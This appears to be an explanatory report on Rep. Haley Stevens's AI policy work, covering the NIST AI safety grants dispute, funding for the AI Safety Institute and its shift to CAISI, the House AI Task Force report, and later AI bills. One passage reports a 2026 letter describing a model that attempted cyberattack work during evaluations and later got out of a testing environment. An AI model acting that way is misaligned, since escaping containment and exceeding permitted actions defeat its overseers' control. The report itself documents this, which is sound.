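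The six members supported NIST's work on trustworthy AI but criticized the research field it was about to fund. They called the field's findings "often self-referential", meaning that researchers cited one another without enough criticism from outside experts. They also complained that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). They wrote that good tests of trustworthiness could take years to develop and that NIST shouldn't rush.

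Their examples included the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This was an odd choice, because the statement was a public warning, not research. They also cited a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, a research organization, as work that had not gone through academic peer review.

The members' more specific complaint was about grants that NIST planned to award without an open competition. NIST officials told committee staff on November 2 that the agency intended to fund two outside groups this way, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a staff briefing on December 11. Two unnamed people quoted in the article said one of the groups was RAND. RAND had helped with Biden's order and had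 received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. The members had reason to ask why no other group could apply, even if RAND was the best choice.

RAND replied that the committee had misrepresented its report and that the report had been peer reviewed under RAND's usual quality checks, according to an updated version of the article reposted as technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023). The two sides may have meant different things by "peer review", since an organization's own review differs from a journal's. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

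Some researchers outside the safety field welcomed the letter. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said Congress was beginning to see "how much measurement matters". In February 2024 the research institute Data & Society went further, arguing in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* that AI safety methods, and many claims about AI itself, lacked scientific validity.

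RAND's later work gives some support to both sides. In January 2024 it published the final results of a study in which teams of three planned biological attacks. All the teams could use the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots. Experts found none of the plans viable, and the chatbots made no statistically detectable difference, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*. Researchers who only wanted to raise the alarm would be unlikely to publish that result. But RAND did not name the chatbots, which made the work harder to check, and a study of only 15 teams could easily have missed a modest effect.

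Walsh (2024) pointed out another limit of the study, which tested whether chatbots helped people plan an attack but not whether they helped with the laboratory work. Other researchers soon began to test that too. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) described tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well GPT-4o helped people with standard tasks such as growing and separating cells.

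By 2026 the risks looked less speculative. In August, Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department about a model that had attempted cyberattack work during evaluations by the US institute and its British counterpart. The same model later got out of a testing environment, according to *Khanna Letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026). The 2023 letter's requests for better methods and open competition were sound. Its advice not to rush now looks weaker, because the models improved while researchers were still working out how to test them.

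### Ten million dollars for the institute

On February 22, 2024, ten weeks after the letter, Stevens and Obernolte asked House appropriators for an additional $10 million to set up the institute. According to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024), NIST would use the money in three ways:

- hire experts in measuring what models can do and in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses
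- support a joint research center on methods for evaluating AI
- support a consortium through which companies and other groups would work with the institute

The four other signers included Lofgren and Jim Baird, a Republican like Lucas. Four senators had made the same request in January, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024), and the House letter repeated at least one of their sentences word for word. Congress provided $10 million for 2024. Stevens's letter probably helped, but it is unlikely to have been decisive because a bipartisan request was already before the Senate.

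Criticizing the institute's grants was consistent with asking for more money. NIST had planned to rely on outside groups partly because it had few experts of its own. With more staff, it could run more tests itself and better judge outside research. The money would also support joint research, so the demand in the letter for open competition still mattered.

### The attempt to put the institute into law

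The Biden administration had created the institute, and a later administration could close it or change its purpose. In July 2024, 50 groups urged Congress to establish it in law, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which signed alongside an AI advocacy group and a technology trade association. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to do so, H.R. 9497, which the Science Committee marked up on September 11.

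Stevens offered two amendments. The first added privacy and confidentiality to the institute's areas of work. She compared AI to a recipe with three ingredients (algorithms, computing power and data) and said testing a model was of little use if its data were poor or insecure. Lofgren supported the amendment, noting that some AI systems leak sensitive data, and the committee adopted it by voice vote, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (2024).

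The bill authorized $10 million a year, and Stevens wanted to remove that limit with her second amendment. She said Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and Canada had pledged $50 million. She said of the American figure, "That's not enough and it's not cutting it." She had requested the same amount in February, but as start-up money for a fiscal year that was almost half over, while the bill would have set the level for later years.

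Lucas replied that $10 million was more than enough for now and that removing the limit would amount to a blank check. He also said NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the $10 million that Congress had provided for the institute alone. Stevens, who had told the committee that $10 million was inadequate, withdrew the amendment so as not to hold up the bill, and the limit stayed in place.

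The bill would also have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lofgren voted for the bill but thought the name change would cause needless confusion at home and abroad. The committee approved the bill, but it did not become law. Obernolte promised in February 2025 to introduce new legislation, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*.

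### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2025 the Trump administration turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The center kept support in both parties, partly because it could help in the competition with China. In May 2025 the two leaders of the House China committee, on which Stevens sits, asked the Commerce Department to give the institute a larger role in understanding Chinese AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute's Role*, 2025).

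CAISI then worked with leading American AI companies and published comparisons of Chinese and American models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praised this work in June but also cited a news report that the White House was reining in the center. The administration had fired CAISI's leader, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, and its next head resigned in July, according to news reports that Khanna cited.

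Stevens also defended NIST as a whole. At the January 2026 hearing with Michael Kratsios, she called it "the little agency that could" and said it was at the forefront of the country's work on AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*. Her campaign against the proposed budget cuts would have helped CAISI too, since the center depends on NIST for money and staff.

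A larger budget would not have protected the center from political interference. McBride (2024) warned in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity* that testing AI systems for safety would draw NIST into political fights and endanger its reputation for neutrality. The turnover at CAISI supports the warning about political fights, but it doesn't show that the center's tests were biased. Another agency running the same tests would also have answered to the White House. The bill that Stevens amended could have set the center's duties in law, but the administration could still have replaced the people carrying them out.

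## The House AI Task Force and the bills that followed

AI bills in the House can go to many committees, such as Judiciary for copyright and Financial Services for lending software. In February 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, created a task force to look at AI as a whole. Each appointed 12 members from the committees most involved (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024), and Jeffries chose Stevens as one of his. Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on several NIST proposals, chaired the group, with Ted Lieu as co-chair.

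The Task Force's members heard from more than 100 experts, wrote a report and disbanded after delivering it on December 17, 2024. The Task Force could not amend bills or send them to the House floor, so the regular committees could decide whether to use the report.

When Stevens joined the Task Force, she said Michigan had "so much to gain" from AI, mentioning autonomous vehicles and scientific research, and promised to work to "minimize the downsides" (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024). In *Balancing Business Innovation While Protecting National Security*, an opinion article she wrote while serving on the Task Force, she said AI would grow exponentially more powerful over her lifetime and could help with problems "from climate change to cancer" if the country also protected privacy and security. She doesn't appear to have published her own response to the finished report.

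### What the Task Force recommended

The task force members counted 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters, in a passage that Iyer and Hendrix quote in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (2024). Some summaries, including ANSI's *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024), give 85 recommendations.

Much of the Task Force's advice was close to what Stevens had been saying for years. It wanted continued federal support for AI research, which had come to $2.9 billion in 2023, and more help in turning university work into products. It also wanted better methods for evaluating AI systems. These points come from the chapter-by-chapter summary in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025).

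On standards, the members wrote that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "only sets the theoretical baseline". They wanted NIST to add voluntary guidance for federal agencies, perhaps including versions of the framework for particular government systems, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST’s AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill*.

The workforce chapter recommended teaching AI in schools and opening more routes into AI jobs. It predicted that generative AI would assist workers in most jobs more than it would replace them, and that about 40 percent of the workforce would need new skills within three years. Stevens had made much the same argument in 2019. Both predictions become less reliable as AI takes on more tasks.

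The Task Force found that small businesses were eager to use AI but often didn't know enough about it, and that new AI companies struggled with high startup costs. It recommended training, a closer look at what small firms lacked and lighter compliance burdens. The report has chapters on agriculture, healthcare and financial services but none on manufacturing, which is surprising because Stevens, who co-wrote it, had spent much of her career on manufacturing.

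The privacy chapter is the closest to Stevens's own bills. In it, the task force advised Congress to promote access to data "in privacy-enhanced ways" and to pass privacy laws that apply to any technology. But the task force wrote the report collectively, and none of the published accounts credits her with any passage.

### Regulation by sector

The Task Force preferred to leave most AI regulation to the agencies that already oversee each field. The Food and Drug Administration would deal with AI in medical devices, and banking regulators would deal with AI in lending. These agencies know their industries, and many existing laws apply whether or not a company uses AI. The members wanted Congress to make sure the agencies had enough expertise and money, and to add rules gradually where existing law fell short.

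Industry groups and practitioners supported the report, according to Kudrin and colleagues, one of whom works on policy at Google. The most enthusiastic reaction that Iyer and Hendrix collected came from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies. He thought the Task Force had been precise about what to regulate and who should do it. In his view, relying on existing regulators would avoid "unnecessary overreach" and concentrate new rules on risks that current laws don't cover.

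Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, liked the emphasis on demonstrable harms. He also complained that current tests of AI often relied more on "vibes" than on verifiable results. Stevens's case for NIST starts from the same problem, though Chilson wanted industry to lead the testing.

Several civil society groups thought the Task Force had asked for too little. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the Task Force's report described many harms but offered "few meaningful policy recommendations". She thought it favored faster adoption even in fields where the benefits of large AI systems were unproven. Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned Congress against writing "blank checks" for AI when the harm would fall on communities of color, and on Black Americans in particular.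 Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty objected that the Task Force had left competition policy to an appendix, even though a few companies control much of the data, computing power and talent.

Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, criticized the sector-by-sector approach. She called it "ex-post", meaning the government would act only after someone was harmed. She wanted Congress to require basic safeguards and transparency early in a product's development.

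Her objection doesn't apply equally to every sector. The Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, so a sector regulator can prevent harm if Congress gives it that power. The objection is harder to answer for a general chatbot, which people may use for both medical advice and schoolwork. No single sector regulator is responsible for it, and the agencies that share the job may each see only part of the problem.

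Some advocates of stricter safety rules still welcomed the report. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy praised its support for more investment in standards, evaluations and research, the work Stevens cared about most. He saw strong safety measures as helping innovation, so his group could support this work even though it wanted much more regulation than the Task Force had proposed.

### State AI laws

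Several states have passed their own AI laws, which Congress can override, or preempt. The Task Force said Congress could write one set of rules for the whole country or ban state AI laws for a number of years. It could also set a floor, which would let states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would not. The members noted that states can experiment and adapt their laws to local needs. They recommended only that Congress commission a study of federal and state AI laws.

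Castro thought the discussion showed the benefits of a single national framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the Task Force "completely punts" on the question. Thierer's description fits the recommendation better, since the study it calls for would leave every state law in place. Fazlullah wanted a strong federal floor and support for state efforts.

Stevens doesn't appear to have taken a public position on overriding state AI laws. In May 2025 she voted against a large tax and spending bill that would have blocked enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. Every other House Democrat who voted also opposed it, mostly because of its tax and health provisions, so her vote is weak evidence of her view of the AI clause. The House passed the bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

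Her party affiliation doesn't settle the matter either. At the Science Committee's September 2024 markup, Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said it was unfortunate that some state legislators were "rushing ahead" on AI without the careful work that NIST could provide, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

If Congress banned state AI laws without passing national rules, it would remove one of the main ways the voluntary NIST guidance Stevens has supported can become binding.

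### Helping small businesses use AI

On September 11, 2024, three months before the Task Force released its report, the Science Committee approved nine AI bills in about an hour and a half. Most of them gave NIST or NSF new work. Frank Lucas, then the committee's chairman, stressed that the bills would not "impose regulations and burdensome requirements".

One was the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, which Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican, had introduced with Stevens. Collins chaired the Research and Technology Subcommittee at the time. He argued that small firms often lacked the resources to develop or use AI, which put them at a disadvantage against large companies.

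Stevens told the committee that Michigan had 900,000 small businesses. She wanted NIST to offer small businesses guidance on AI like its Small Business Cybersecurity Corner, a website that explains computer security risks and precautions to firms without their own experts. Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, offered an amendment to involve the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose centers could give manufacturers training as well as written advice. The committee adopted the amendment and approved the bill by voice vote, but Congress did not enact it before the session ended.

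The bill made more progress in the next Congress. The committee approved it unanimously in the summer of 2025, and the House passed it on February 23, 2026. According to Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *House Passes Rep. Stevens’ Bipartisan Bill to Help Small Businesses* (2026), NIST would have to:

- publish guidance to help small businesses understand, evaluate and adopt AI, including technical standards, best practices and case studies
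- update the guidance every two years
- report to Congress after four years with comments from small businesses and suggestions for improvement

A machine shop with 30 employees, for instance, might consider an AI camera system to spot faulty parts. The owner would want to know how often it misses a fault, whether it has worked with similar parts and whether it sends images of a customer's designs off-site. A large manufacturer can pay engineers and lawyers to find out. With good guidance, the owner would at least know what to ask, and a case study from another shop might show which answers to distrust.

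The guidance would not help much with the cost of the system or of complying with other rules, which the Task Force had also identified as problems. Two years is also a long time between updates. Advice on which tasks AI can do reliably will probably be out of date sooner, though advice on who should check a system's work may last that long.

The press release said that passing bills like this one made Stevens "the most effective Democrat in Congress on science and technology issues". House passage is an achievement for a member of the minority, but the Senate still has to pass the bill and has until January 2027 to do so.

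### The June 2026 markup

Kudrin and colleagues doubted in early 2025 whether the Task Force's report would influence Congress, because the new administration wanted only light regulation of AI. The Science Committee's bills fit that policy more easily than new rules for companies would have. In June 2026 the committee, by then chaired by Brian Babin of Texas, approved ten more AI bills. They cover many of the Task Force's subjects, but most began earlier.

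| Bill | What it would do | Similar bill at the 2024 markup | Related subject in the Task Force report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act | Give researchers shared computing power and data | Same name | Open AI research |
| NSF AI Education Act | Fund scholarships and training | Same name | Education and workforce |
| LIFT AI Act | Support AI lessons and teacher training in schools | Same name | AI literacy |
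| Workforce for AI Trust Act | Train people to build and evaluate trustworthy AI | Same name | Workforce skills |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Establish an AI testing center at NIST by law | AI Advancement and Reliability Act | AI evaluation |
| READ AI Models Act | Create templates for documenting AI models | AI Development Practices Act | Transparency |
| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act | Support ways to detect and label AI-made content | None | Content authenticity |
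| AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act | Help agencies prepare data for training AI | None | Access to data |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act | Improve measurement of data centers' energy and water use | None | Energy and data centers |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act | Collect voluntary reports of AI failures and weaknesses | None | AI evaluation, in general terms |

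The committee had approved versions of the six older proposals before the Task Force's report came out, so the report cannot have prompted them. Some of the same people worked on both the report and the proposals. Obernolte and Lieu, for example, sponsored the 2024 bill for a testing center while they led the Task Force. The report may have helped keep these ideas under consideration in the new Congress.

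Stevens's role in the June markup is hard to determine. None of the amendments listed by the House Science Committee was hers, and the committee's summary gives vote totals without names. Eight bills passed unanimously and the other two had one opponent each, so her vote could not have changed any result.

In 2024 Stevens called $10 million a year inadequate for the testing center and proposed an amendment to remove the limit, but withdrew the amendment. In 2026 Obernolte, the center's leading Republican supporter, proposed authorizing $100 million, then withdrew his amendment too. His proposal of ten times the earlier amount makes her objection look reasonable. The bill would also bar the center from making or enforcing rules, according to the House Science Committee's description.

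The committee agreed to have the center study AI systems that do AI research by themselves, and to support standards for AI agents, which can act on a user's behalf. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina withdrew an amendment on assessing AI's safety for children.

The sharper disagreements were over education. Andrea Salinas of Oregon proposed allowing up to eight AI centers at community colleges and technical schools, as the 2024 version of the education bill had, but the committee voted her amendment down. It also rejected Foushee's attempt to write into law an NSF program that helps less well-funded colleges take part in AI research. In 2024, when he was chairman, Lucas had co-sponsored a bill to expand that program.

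After the Task Force disbanded, Lieu introduced a bill that combined several bipartisan proposals based on its recommendations. A month later he joined Don Beyer and Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, in sponsoring a bill that would require federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, except for national security systems. FedScoop did not name Stevens as a sponsor. Beyer had asked at her 2022 hearing how long AI guidance could remain voluntary. The bill would make the framework mandatory for agencies, and companies that wanted to sell AI to them might have to meet related standards, but other companies could still ignore it.
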